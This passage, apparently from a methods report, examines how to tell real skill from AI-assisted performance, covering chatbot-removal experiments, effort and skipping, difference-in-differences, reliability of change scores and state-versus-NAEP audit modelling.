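The average may hide differences in how people used the chatbot. Afterwards, 61 percent of the group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, much like the controls. The few who reported not using it solved 89 percent. These groups had done about equally well on the easy problems, which suggests they started with similar skill. However, participants chose how to use the chatbot. Someone who wanted to finish quickly would have had reason both to copy answers and to skip problems, and three easy problems would hardly have revealed that.

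The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. The 201 recruits answered one question alone, then five with or without the chatbot, then three alone. Former chatbot users got 76 percent of the final questions right, compared with 89 percent of controls, and skipped 8 percent, compared with 1 percent. Here the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. Both differences were statistically significant and remained so after the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the chatbot group. But only 168 people were left after exclusions, so the difference in skip rates is based on about 20 skipped questions in the chatbot group and a handful among controls.

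The evidence that people did worse after losing the chatbot is therefore fairly good, at least for the first few minutes. The evidence that they gave up more often is weaker. It is clearest in the reading experiment, which was small. In the larger of the two fraction experiments, it depends on comparing people who chose to use the chatbot in different ways.

### How much of the gap was skipping

The researchers counted skipped fraction problems as wrong, so the solve rates combine giving up with getting things wrong. Simple arithmetic can separate them. In the first experiment, chatbot users attempted 80 percent of the final problems and solved 57 percent, so they were right on 57 ÷ 80, or about 71 percent, of the problems they attempted. If they had skipped only 11 percent, as the controls did, and had been just as accurate on the extra problems, they would have solved:

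0.89 × 71 percent ≈ 63 percent

Skipping then explains about six of the 17 points between the groups. The same calculation for all three experiments gives:

| Experiment | Solved (chatbot users, controls) | Skipped (chatbot users, controls) | Correct when attempted (chatbot users, controls) | Gap in points | Points due to skipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, fractions | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% | 71%, 83% | 17 | About 6 |
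| Second, fractions | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% | 79%, 83% | 6 | About 2 |
| Third, reading | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% | 83%, 90% | 13 | About 6 |

The reading row also assumes that the researchers marked answers given in under five seconds as wrong.

People tend to skip the problems they find hardest, so they would probably have solved a smaller share of those than of the ones they attempted. If so, assuming equal accuracy overstates the effect of skipping, which would explain less than six points. In the first experiment, skipping cannot explain more than nine points, because the skip rates differ by only nine points.

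People who have lost a chatbot may also answer carelessly, not just skip questions, since the American students who were paid became more accurate on the questions they attempted. Low effort could therefore explain some of the other 11 points in the first experiment. Some could also be due to practice, since people who copied answers had done fewer fractions themselves, and some to the flawed exclusions. The data don't show how many of the 11 points are due to each cause.

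Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. People who see a chatbot finish a task in seconds may come to expect the task to be quick, so doing it themselves feels slow. People who never struggle with a problem may also fail to learn what they can manage alone. The experiments tested neither idea. Participants may simply have been annoyed to lose a useful tool halfway through, whereas the controls lost only a sidebar, which mattered less. It is also unknown whether the effect would grow over a year of daily use or disappear after a short break, because participants took the final test immediately.

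Payment might have changed how people performed without help. In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues paid 18 cents for each puzzle solved in the last phase, and people who lost cheap help were slower but no less accurate. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 1,174 Argentine adults could earn gift cards for their performance, and those who had used AI did no worse than the rest on follow-up questions without it. Both results fit the idea that effort explains part of the loss, but the tasks and kinds of help were too different to prove it.

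### Noticing low effort, or preventing it

The easiest remedy is to record skips and times. The insurance office's software could log how long a handler had each audit claim open and which documents they read. It is hard to decide what counts as too fast, because an experienced handler may need only a few seconds to refuse a claim on a policy that expired last year. The manager could set the threshold for each claim by timing a few good handlers who are known to be trying.

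Response time is also a better measure of effort on some tasks than on others. Researchers developed the usual measure for multiple-choice questions that people must answer before moving on. *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests* (Wise and Gao, 2017) outlines a process meant to overcome this limit. An employer would need such a process to measure effort on written reports or diagnoses. However, no time threshold can be used to detect that a technician left a fault report open while answering messages.

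Throwing out rapid answers can create a new bias. Some people guess because they don't know the answer, so removing their guesses makes the group look more skilled than it is. If heavy users of the tool guess more often, filtering will remove more of their answers and hide the loss of skill the audit was meant to find. The manager should calculate the results both with and without the rapid answers. If the conclusion changes, the results depend too much on effort for the audit to settle the question.

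Paying a random subgroup for accuracy gives a direct estimate of how much effort matters. Just before an audit, an employer could tell a random half of the participants that they will receive a small sum for each correct decision. Doing this both in branches that have the AI and in similar branches that do not would show whether the AI has changed people's effort. Suppose payment raises accuracy by two points in branches without the AI and by eight in branches with it. About six points of any apparent loss of skill would then be a loss of effort.

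Twelve handlers are far too few for this. With six in each group and 20 claims each, chance alone could shift the estimate by about 11 points in either direction, and payment raised the American students' share of correct answers by only about five points. A company would need roughly 1,200 decisions in each group for a good chance of detecting an effect that small, or more if its handlers differ much in skill. The payment also works best as a surprise, and a company can surprise its staff only once or twice. Since the payment makes secret use of AI more tempting, the paid audit should be held in a supervised room.

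Shorter tasks are easier to arrange. The American students rarely left questions blank in the first half of their test, even when nobody paid them. A 12-minute test would have avoided most of the blanks, though not the lower accuracy on attempted questions. It would also have been less reliable, since by the formula for test length, halving a test lowers a reliability of 0.7 to about 0.54. The insurance manager could avoid this loss of reliability by giving each handler three or four audit claims on each of several days. The sessions would have to be infrequent enough that people don't tire of them, as the university students may have done by the fourth week.

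Short batches with recorded times are the practical choice for the insurance office. Using real claims should also encourage handlers to try, because a customer is waiting for the decision even if the handler gets no reward for the result. No customer is waiting on the lift company's simulated tests, so the company has a better reason than the insurance office to try the payment experiment, if it is large enough.

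### Whether giving up is a kind of incompetence

All these remedies treat low effort as measurement error. That fits the definition of unassisted competence, which concerns what people *can* do. But an employer also needs to know what people will do, because someone who could find a mistake but doesn't bother still lets it through.

Persistence is one element of performance, and how much it should count depends on the claim the audit is testing. An on-call technician with passengers trapped in a lift has every reason to keep trying, so giving up on a dull simulated fault is weak evidence of how that technician would act in an emergency. A paid test would be fairer. But consider a supervisor who checks the tool's recommendations all day. Most of the recommendations are right, and the supervisor gets no reward for reading the fortieth file as carefully as the first. Willingness to keep going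 without a reward is much of the skill in that job, so an audit that paid for accuracy or discarded rapid answers would miss the failures the company should worry about.

Persistence matters for apprentices too, because it affects how much they learn. Liu and colleagues cite research that ranks it among the strongest predictors of long-term learning.

Skipped claims are still worth reporting separately from wrong answers, because low effort and lack of knowledge need different remedies. An envelope of cash made American students try harder within minutes, but it could not teach the weakest of them any mathematics. Suppose two handlers each decide 60 percent of their audit claims correctly. One attempts every claim and gets 40 percent wrong, while the other skips 30 percent and gets 86 percent of the rest right. The first probably needs teaching, while the second may need a reason to carry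 on or may be skipping the claims they don't understand. The manager can check for the latter by looking at what the skipped claims have in common.

Skipping can be the right decision at work. A handler who refers a doubtful claim to a senior colleague does better than one who guesses, but the people in the experiments had no colleague to ask. The audit form should therefore include "refer to a colleague" as a separate answer, so that the manager does not mistake good judgement for giving up.

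## Calculating inflation from the two measures

Once an organisation has assisted and unassisted results that it trusts, it can estimate inflation by subtraction. It is harder to decide which results to compare and how much to trust the estimate.

In an invented example, a tax authority has 100 reviewers who decide which tax returns need investigating, and senior inspectors later establish whether each decision was right. Before the reviewers get an AI tool, they average 70 percent correct, and their individual results have a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points. A year later, they average 82 percent with the tool and 71 percent on comparable returns without it.

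assisted gain = (82 − 70) ÷ 10 = 1.2 SD

unassisted gain = (71 − 70) ÷ 10 = 0.1 SD

inflation = 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 SD

If the director claims that "our staff improved", 1.1 of the 1.2 SD is inflation.

Both gains are divided by the SD from before the tool arrived. AI often pulls people's results closer together, and if the SD with the tool were only 5 points, dividing by that would turn the same 12-point gain into 2.4 SD.

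The inflation estimate is today's gap of 11 points divided by the SD of 10. The starting figure of 70 percent cancels out because ordinary work and unassisted work were the same before the tool arrived, whereas a state exam and a national test each have their own starting point. An office that began auditing late can therefore still estimate this kind of inflation if it has a reasonable figure for the SD, but it cannot estimate any earlier change in the reviewers' own ability.

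### What would have happened without the tool

The reviewers' unassisted average rose by a point, so the director might conclude that the tool did no harm. But it might have risen further without the tool. Suppose the authority has a second office of 100 reviewers, who also averaged 70 percent and did not get the tool. A year later they score 73 percent on the same audit returns, a gain of 0.3 SD. Subtracting one office's change from the other's gives an estimate of the tool's effect, a method that economists call *difference-in-differences*:

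effect on unassisted competence = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 SD

By this estimate, the first office's reviewers score two points lower without the tool than they would have if they had never had it. If the effect is real, most of it is probably learning they missed rather than skill they lost, since their average rose.

Because both offices receive the same audit returns, the difficulty of the returns doesn't affect the estimated difference between them. If this year's returns happen to be three points harder than last year's, both offices score three points lower and the difference stays the same. The inflation estimate, however, would rise from 1.1 to 1.4 SD, because the first office would score 68 percent without the tool instead of 71.

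The method assumes that, without the tool, the first office would have gained as much as the second. No calculation can confirm this, and it would be false if, say, the second office had hired an excellent trainer that spring. The best check is to audit both offices several times before the first one receives the tool. If their results were already diverging, the comparison is unreliable.

Repeated audits also show how a change unfolded. In *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, Mohiyeddini (2026) argues that evaluators rely far too much on one measurement before and one after. Two measurements cannot distinguish a steady decline from a sharp drop followed by a recovery. Mohiyeddini recommends measuring more often and estimating a separate rate of change for each phase, such as the months before and after a tool arrives. Mohiyeddini even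 claims that a single difference misrepresents what change is. That seems too strong for a director who only wants to know whether the staff could cope without the tool today, but a director deciding whether to withdraw it needs to know whether their ability to cope without it is declining.

The authority should count only reviewers who took both audits. Suppose ten weak reviewers, who averaged 55 percent, leave during the year. The other 90 would average 71.7 percent even if none had learned anything, a larger rise than the office measured.

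Offices that start at different levels cause a subtler problem. If the second office had started at 65 percent and risen to 68, comparing gains would still put the first office two points behind. But an analyst could reasonably compare the reviewers' later results with what their earlier results would predict instead. If earlier and later results correlate at 0.6 and have the same spread, reviewers who start five points higher will on average finish three points higher. The first office did finish three points higher, so this analysis would show no effect.

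Psychologists have known for decades that two defensible analyses of the same before-and-after data can contradict each other in this way. Comparing gains gives the right answer if the gap between the offices would have lasted, and the other approach does if the gap would have closed, for instance because the second office had just had an unlucky year. Extreme results tend to move back towards the average, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. An authority that gives the tool to its worst-performing office will therefore probably see an improvement whatever the tool does. Choosing offices with similar starting averages avoids most of this problem, and drawing lots among more offices would be better still.

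### How certain the loss is

A different 100 reviewers would have produced a slightly different result. The *standard error* measures how far chance typically moves an estimate. For the difference between the two offices, it depends on the number of reviewers and on the correlation between their results before and after, here 0.6:

standard error = √[2 × (1 − 0.6) × (1/100 + 1/100)] = √0.016 ≈ 0.13 SD

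The usual 95 percent range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from a loss of 0.45 SD to a gain of 0.05 SD. The authority therefore cannot distinguish the loss from zero. It also should not announce that the tool is harmless, because the data are compatible with a loss of more than four points.

The inflation estimate is much more reliable. Even if the reviewers' assisted and unassisted results were uncorrelated, its standard error would be only about 0.14 SD, which is small compared with 1.1. The director can be confident that the claim that staff have improved is mostly wrong, even without knowing whether the tool has held them back.

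If the true loss is 0.2 SD, a comparison of two offices this size has only about one chance in three of detecting it. Researchers usually want a chance of at least 80 percent, which they call 80 percent *power*. The number of reviewers that requires is:

reviewers per office = 4 × (1 − 0.6) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 314

The 1.96 comes from the 95 percent range and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Detecting a loss half as large would take four times as many reviewers, or about 1,250 per office. A longer, more accurate audit would reduce the number needed by raising the correlation between the two results. With a correlation of 0.8, about 157 reviewers per office would be enough to detect the original loss. The insurance office has only twelve handlers, so a comparison with a similar office could reliably detect only a loss of about one SD or more.

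These figures are optimistic because they include only the chance variation that comes from the reviewers. People in the same office also share a manager, a caseload and flu outbreaks. If these shared factors typically move an office's average by 0.1 SD in a year, the standard error rises from 0.13 to 0.19. Increasing each office to 314 reviewers would reduce it only to 0.16, but spreading roughly the same total number of people over ten offices with the tool and ten without would reduce it to about 0.08. An organisation with a choice should therefore audit a few people in each of many offices rather than concentrate the audit in two.

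### Why individual results are a poor guide

A manager who has an audit result for every reviewer may want to know who has lost the most skill. Suppose each reviewer's result before the tool came from about 200 returns and has a reliability of 0.9, while the audit used about 70 returns and has a reliability of 0.7. The spread of results is the same both times. The formula for the reliability of a difference, which also applied to New York's audit questions, gives:

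reliability of the change = (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

Half of the variation in the reviewers' changes is therefore chance. If one reviewer's result fell by ten points while the office average rose by one, that reviewer's change was 11 points below the average change. Only half of such a difference is typically real, so the best estimate of the reviewer's true change is 5.5 points below the average, a loss of 4.5 points. Statisticians call this adjustment towards the average *shrinkage*. Even the adjusted estimate could easily be wrong by nine points, and there is about one chance in six that the reviewer has not got worse.

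Researchers who track individuals over time face the same difficulty. In an example from *Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores*, two intelligence tests correlate at 0.8, and a person's score has to change by about 12 or 16 points, depending on which of two formulas researchers use, before they can rule out chance. The paper also recommends allowing for practice effects. According to *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016), the psychologists Cronbach and Furby told researchers who ask about gain scores that they would "ordinarily be better advised to frame their questions in other ways".

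A comparison of offices can be precise even when each reviewer's change is nearly useless as a measure. If the correlation between earlier and later results were 0.75 instead of 0.6, the standard error for the two offices would fall from 0.13 to 0.10, but the reliability of each reviewer's change would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. *The reliability paradox*, an article about psychological tests, explains that the same subtraction that makes a treatment's effect easier to detect also makes people harder to rank.

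*Beyond classical metrics* points out that in the extreme case where everyone changes by exactly the same amount, even a perfect measure can have a difference score with a reliability close to zero, because there are no differences between people to detect. Low reliability is therefore no reason to distrust the office's average.

Mohiyeddini acknowledges that individual changes can be reliable when both tests are accurate and people really do change by very different amounts. AI could have such varied effects if some reviewers stop thinking while others learn from the tool's explanations. If each test had a reliability of 0.95 and the two correlated at 0.5, the change would have a reliability of 0.9. But reaching 0.95 on each test would take about 400 returns per reviewer in each round. Few employers would give up the tool for that long, and the reviewers would get a good deal of practice.

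Ranking teams is not automatically safer. In *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data*, Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2026) analysed a questionnaire that 1,517 students completed before and after a statewide programme. The students belonged to 89 groups, each with its own teacher, in 32 school districts. Changes in score were most reliable for individual students and least reliable for districts. Many groups were small, some with only two students, so a group's average could depend heavily on who was in it. When the researchers ignored the groups or the individual students within a district, the districts' changes looked more reliable than they were. A company would make the same mistake if it calculated an average for each team and treated those averages as exact.

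Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues note that the American professional standards for testing require anyone who acts on a difference between scores to report how reliable that difference is. Mohiyeddini observes that most published evaluations omit the figures needed to calculate this reliability. An employer who wants to use audit results in a decision about one person should at least calculate it first.

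### When the audit is noisy too

Audits also have errors, although we have so far treated the audit result as correct and judged the assisted result against it. NAEP, the national test that researchers use to audit state exams, covers only about 1,750 students per state in each grade and subject, so a state's average can rise or fall just because a different sample of students took the test.

*Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) models both tests as imperfect. It compares two-year changes in reading and mathematics in grades four and eight, excluding the pandemic period and states that had changed their exams. For the years since 2015, it uses 327 pairs of changes, each from one state, grade, subject and two-year period.

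The model starts by separating each observed change into two parts:

observed change = true change + error

The researchers know roughly how large NAEP's sampling errors are, so they can subtract the variation those errors would produce from the observed variation to estimate how much the states' true changes differ. They found that NAEP's two-year changes had a reliability of only 0.45, which means that more than half the variation between states was noise.

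The next quantity is the *bias*, the average difference between the two tests. State exam scores rose by 0.029 SD on average, while NAEP scores fell by 0.018 SD:

bias = 0.029 − (−0.018) = 0.047 SD every two years

The gap in Texas reading scores in the 1990s was roughly two to four times as large over the same length of time. Reardon and colleagues do not call all of it inflation, because state exams may also better match what schools are meant to teach.

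The bias is an average across states. The model also estimates the correlation between the true changes, which measures how closely states' gains on their own exams tracked their gains on NAEP. The first estimate was 0.58, but it left out an important source of error in the state exams. If the few repeated questions that link one year's exam to the next are unrepresentative, all students' scores shift together, so testing more students does not reduce this error.

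States do not publish the size of this *linking error*. Reardon and colleagues estimated it from how much the changes on a state's exams differed between grades, after subtracting the real differences that NAEP suggested. Allowing for the error reduced the estimated reliability of changes on state exams from 0.99 to between 0.49 and 0.61, and raised the correlation to between 0.74 and 0.83. The two tests therefore agree fairly well about which states are improving, even though the state exams exaggerate the improvement.

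The model can then predict a state's true change on NAEP from its exam alone. It does this by shrinkage, much as in the case of the individual reviewer:

predicted NAEP change = average NAEP change + 0.26 × (state's exam change − average exam change)

The 0.26 is the covariance of the two true changes, a measure of how far they vary together, divided by the total variance of the observed exam changes (0.0021 ÷ 0.0080). A state whose exam gain is 0.10 SD above average should therefore expect to be only about 0.026 SD above average on NAEP. In absolute terms, a state that reports a gain of 0.129 SD has a predicted gain of:

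−0.018 + 0.26 × 0.10 = 0.008 SD

That is almost nothing. Linking error does not affect this prediction because the formula uses only the total variance of the exam results, regardless of how much of that variance is error.

When both results are available, the model combines them using weights of about 0.33 for NAEP and 0.18 for the state exam, calculated from the published estimates. For example, a state that is 0.02 SD above average on NAEP and 0.10 SD above average on its exam has an estimated true change about 0.024 SD above average (0.33 × 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.10). The table shows the typical error of each method of estimating a state's true change on NAEP.

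| Estimate of a state's true NAEP change | Typical error (SD) |
| --- | --- |
| The state exam's change, as reported | 0.087 |
| The state exam's change minus the average bias | 0.074 |
| NAEP's own reported change | 0.047 |
| The average NAEP change, applied to every state | 0.040 |
| Prediction from the state exam, with shrinkage | 0.033 |
| Both tests combined, with shrinkage | 0.027 |

Subtracting the average bias helps less than one might expect because the gap between exam and audit varies so much from state to state. Combining the two tests gives a much better estimate than using either alone.

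Reardon and colleagues did not include an estimate that assigns the average change to every state, but it can be calculated from their figures and is a useful baseline for the others. Over two years, states' changes differ so little that assuming they are all the same is more accurate than relying on each state's own NAEP result. Part of the benefit of shrinkage therefore comes from this similarity rather than from the second test. Shrinkage also pulls the result of any truly exceptional state towards the average, understating what that state achieved.

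The exact figures depend on the researchers' choices. In Reardon and colleagues' May 2026 version, NAEP's reliability was 0.38, the bias was 0.049 SD, and an exam gain 0.10 SD above average predicted about 0.02 SD on NAEP. Combining the tests reduced the typical error from 0.046 to 0.022 SD. The August revision, which supplies the figures above, added NAEP results from states without a comparable exam and used the regular NAEP averages instead of averages adjusted for excluded students. The broad conclusions did not change, but the combined estimate became somewhat less accurate.

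The relationship between the tests also varies over time. When the researchers fitted the model to earlier years and predicted NAEP changes for 2022 to 2024 from state exams alone, the typical error was 0.030 SD. When they predicted the changes for 2015 to 2017 and 2017 to 2019 from the other periods, the typical errors were 0.048 and 0.057 SD, slightly larger than NAEP's own error in those years.

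### Why one company cannot fit this model

To do the same with its teams, a company would use assisted results in place of the state exam and AI-withheld cases in place of NAEP. It would have to estimate how much the teams' true changes vary and how closely the two kinds of change are related. Five pairs of results are too few for these estimates, though hundreds can be enough. If a company with five teams found a correlation of 0.58, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.6 to 0.97, so the teams that improved most with the AI could be the ones that improved most without it or the ones that improved least.

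Waiting for more data may not solve this. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new exams, only 17 percent of state results were comparable from one period to the next. After a major update to an AI tool, assisted results may likewise no longer be comparable with earlier ones, and these updates are far more frequent than new exams.

The company cannot simply use the figure of 0.26 either, because it comes from two tests on which students supply all the answers. The relationship may also depend on how people use the tool, as it did in the logic-puzzle experiment.

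A software vendor or an industry association could pool audits from several hundred teams that use the same tool and fit the model properly. A single company can still apply the model's principle. If one team's unassisted result falls by eight points while the others hardly change, the true fall is probably smaller than eight, and it would be better to audit the team again than to reorganise it.

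### Ceilings and individual cases

An audit that is too easy can hide the effect it is meant to detect. If the tax reviewers had already got 94 percent of the audit returns right before the tool arrived, the second office could have gained six points at most, and its best reviewers almost nothing. The authority would then have underestimated how much the first office's reviewers had failed to learn. Returns that people get right perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the time leave room for scores to rise or fall.

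Some education researchers allow for ceilings by using the *normalised gain*, or Hake's g, which divides a gain by the room left for improvement. The tax office's assisted result rose by 12 of a possible 30 points, a normalised gain of 0.4. An office that rose from 90 to 94 percent would have the same normalised gain, although it gained only four points. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* cautions that this calculation, like one based on raw scores, assumes that a point means the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. If the last few returns are much harder than the rest, neither the raw gain nor the normalised gain is quite right. The authority could calculate both and check whether they lead to the same conclusion.

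Averages can also conceal changes in particular skills. Suppose 20 of the 70 audit returns involve foreign income. In the first office, unassisted accuracy on those falls from 70 to 61 percent, while accuracy on the other 50 rises from 70 to 75. The average is still 71 percent:

(20 × 61 + 50 × 75) ÷ 70 = 71

If the second office improved by three points on both kinds of return, the tool may have badly affected only one skill.

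Test designers look for such patterns by checking for *differential item functioning* (DIF). A question shows DIF if equally able people from two groups, judged by their overall ability, have different chances of answering it correctly. One common method, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, sorts people into bands with similar total scores, compares the two groups within each band, and combines the results. The tax authority could compare reviewers from the two offices who had similar totals and see whether those with the tool did worse on foreign income. In *Results of NAEP Differential Item Functioning Analyses for the Mathematics Assessment*, the US National Center for Education Statistics describes how NAEP puts each right-or-wrong question into one of three categories, from no DIF to a strong indication of it.

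DIF can also help researchers look for inflated scores. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, explored this by tracking how the pattern of DIF on NAEP's eighth-grade mathematics test changed between 1990 and 2000 in five states with large gains and five with small ones. Koretz and Béguin suggest a similar check for exams with embedded audit questions, using those questions as a fixed reference point for judging whether the familiar questions had become easier.

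A difference on one kind of case does not prove that the AI caused it. Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for a question to be biased. The first office might have lost its specialist in foreign income. The difference could also be due to chance. An authority that checks ten kinds of return, each at the usual 5 percent threshold, has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. It should decide in advance which kinds to check, starting with the ones the tool handles most often.

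DIF also measures only relative differences. If the reviewers had become worse by the same amount at every kind of return, no kind would stand out, and only the comparison with the second office would reveal the loss.

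## What experiments find when the AI is removed

An experiment that gives people an AI and then takes it away works much like an audit. Results with the AI are the targeted measure, results without it are the audit test, and a control group that never had the AI corresponds to the tax authority's second office. How much the experiment can show depends on what the control group did in the meantime and how soon the researchers tested everyone.

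### Two chatbots in mathematics classes

One of the largest experiments involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), earlier titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems on it and then took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised.

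The control classes practised with their textbooks and notes. Other classes had one of two versions of a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The unrestricted version behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. For the guided version, teachers supplied the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to give hints but not the answer.

| | Practice, with the chatbot | Exam, without it |
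| --- | --- | --- |
| Control classes, average mark | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted chatbot, difference from control | +14 points (+0.48 SD) | −5 points (−0.19 SD) |
| Guided chatbot, difference from control | +36 points (+1.26 SD) | −0.4 points (−0.01 SD) |

During practice, students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the control classes, and those with the guided chatbot scored 127 percent higher, though the control classes' averages were low. On the exam, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control classes. Allowing for chance, that loss was plausibly between 0.04 and 0.35 standard deviations (SD). The guided chatbot's effect on the exam was probably between a loss of 0.11 SD and a gain of 0.08 SD.

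If the school had claimed that its students were now better at mathematics, the inflation would have been:

unrestricted chatbot: 0.48 − (−0.19) = 0.67 SD

guided chatbot: 1.26 − (−0.01) = 1.27 SD

The guided chatbot produced almost twice as much inflation as the other one but did no detectable harm. A school that judged them by the gap between assisted and unassisted results would have withdrawn the guided chatbot and kept the more harmful one.

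The unrestricted chatbot answered correctly only 51 percent of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. If its mistakes had taught students bad methods, they should have done worst on the exam problems that matched those mistakes. But its reasoning errors, by far the most common kind, badly hurt students' practice marks and had little visible effect on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. The evidence is indirect, because the estimated exam loss on problems the chatbot always got right is too imprecise to rule out zero.

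The practice and the exam both counted towards the Turkish students' grades, so boredom is a less likely explanation here than in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, where participants lost nothing by skipping a problem.

### Work that is new to everyone

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested in 2024 whether AI lets people do work they never trained for. The participants were consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), most of whom had little or no coding experience. Each did two of three 90-minute data science tasks, which involved writing code, interpreting statistics or building a predictive model. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong without human help. One group had ChatGPT and a short course in using it. The control group had a course in using Google and the websites that programmers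 usually consult.

Among the 487 consultants who finished, those with ChatGPT outscored the control group by 49 points in coding, 20 in statistics and 18 in prediction. In coding they came within 14 points of BCG's own data scientists, who worked without AI, while the control group fell 63 points short. All the consultants then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did about equally well.

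If BCG had taken the assisted scores as proof that its consultants had learned data science, almost the entire gain would have been inflation. It is less clear that ChatGPT stopped anyone from learning. BCG (2024) reports that consultants who had done the coding task did no better on the coding question than those who had not, so there may have been little learning for ChatGPT to prevent. The test was also unannounced, and its five questions are a crude measure. One asked for the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, which many people know from school. A newer version, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, more cautiously reports "no evidence" that the ChatGPT group did better.

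In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the control group did learn something, which makes the comparison more informative. The researchers recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

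The AI group scored about four points lower, a difference of 0.74 SD. With so few people, the true difference could easily be as small as 0.2 SD or as large as 1.3. When planning the main study, the researchers sensibly assumed that the 1.7 SD difference from an earlier 20-person trial was an overestimate.

The assistant did not save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with it. But four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with the assistant finished.

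The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which was probably good practice. This is a problem for employers who expect programmers to check an AI's code, which requires this skill.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six small groups. The groups that mostly had the assistant write or repair their code, twelve people in all, had average quiz scores between 24 and 39 percent. Another twelve people were in groups that asked it to explain things, sometimes alongside requests for code, and those groups averaged between 65 and 86 percent. The highest average came from a group of two people, who generated the code first and then questioned the assistant about it. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable programmers may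 simply have asked better questions.

Of the 52 participants, 29 said they had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, calls the participants "mostly junior". The control group averaged higher at every level of experience. Some of these subgroups were tiny, but there is no sign that experience protected people when the material was new.

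The researchers had difficulty getting a control group to work without AI. In the first trial, about 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the second, about 25 percent did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording.

All these tests followed within minutes of the work. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) adds a second test two days later. People with AI earned a higher grade on a programming task than those without it (0.89 compared with 0.69) but scored lower on a quiz straight afterwards (0.41 compared with 0.53). After 48 hours the quiz scores were 0.39 and 0.52. The gap stayed about the same, so the AI users had taken in less during the session but did not forget it faster.

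The quiz partly measured people's memory of their own work. For one question, people had to recall a line of code from their submission. Straight after the session, 85 percent of the control group and 48 percent of the AI group could do this accurately. Someone who pasted in a line has little reason to remember it, but may still be able to write a similar one.

### Logic puzzles with priced help

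Unlike most of the other experiments, the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues included a proper test before the AI was introduced. The 124 participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with AI help available to some of them, then alone again for about eight. In each puzzle they arranged six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. They had two attempts and then saw the correct order, so they could learn even from puzzles they hadn't solved.

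Participants earned a point for each puzzle they solved, and each point was worth 15 cents in the first two phases. One group with access to help lost 0.1 points each time they asked for it, and another lost 0.18. The researchers could not force people to rely on the AI, so they assigned the price of help at random to see whether cheaper help made people use more of it and learn less.

The results point that way but are inconclusive. People asked for help 6.7 times on average when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive, but requests varied so much between people that chance could explain the difference. From the first phase to the last, the control group improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66, and the group with cheap help by 1.32. Even the difference between the control group and the group with cheap help passes only a lenient statistical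 test. In the last phase, the group with expensive help was the fastest, at 87 seconds per puzzle, so only cheap help was associated with slower work.

The results are weak partly because 33 of the 82 people who could have asked for help never did. Including them in the group comparison dilutes any effect of the AI.

Comparing people who asked with people who did not gives a sharper contrast, though it is no longer a randomised comparison. It produced the prediction errors mentioned earlier: forecasts of later solo performance were 0.22 correct objects per minute too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for the rest. These two errors are really a single finding. A prediction line that researchers fit to everyone has errors that average out to zero, so an overestimate for the 49 people who asked has to be balanced by an underestimate for the other 75:

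49 × 0.22 ≈ 75 × 0.15 ≈ 11

Wu and colleagues then tried to find out which habits went with learning. Speed and accuracy are both imperfect signs of skill, since a careful person may be slow and a lucky one may be fast. The researchers therefore used a *latent ability model*, which treats skill as a hidden quantity and infers it from both signs together:

accuracy = average accuracy + ability + chance

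response time (on a logarithmic scale) = average time − ability + chance

final ability = initial ability + change

They explained the change with each person's initial ability and *solo share*, the fraction of the time on a puzzle that the person spends working before first asking for help. Someone who works alone for 60 seconds, asks for help and finishes after 100 seconds has a solo share of 0.6. Someone who never asks has a solo share of 1. With everything on standardised scales, the estimate was:

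expected change = 0.67 − 0.53 × initial ability + 0.125 × solo share

The typical participant improved, and those who started out weaker or worked longer before asking for help improved more. One extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster responses in the last phase. The number of requests was unrelated to learning once the researchers controlled for initial ability.

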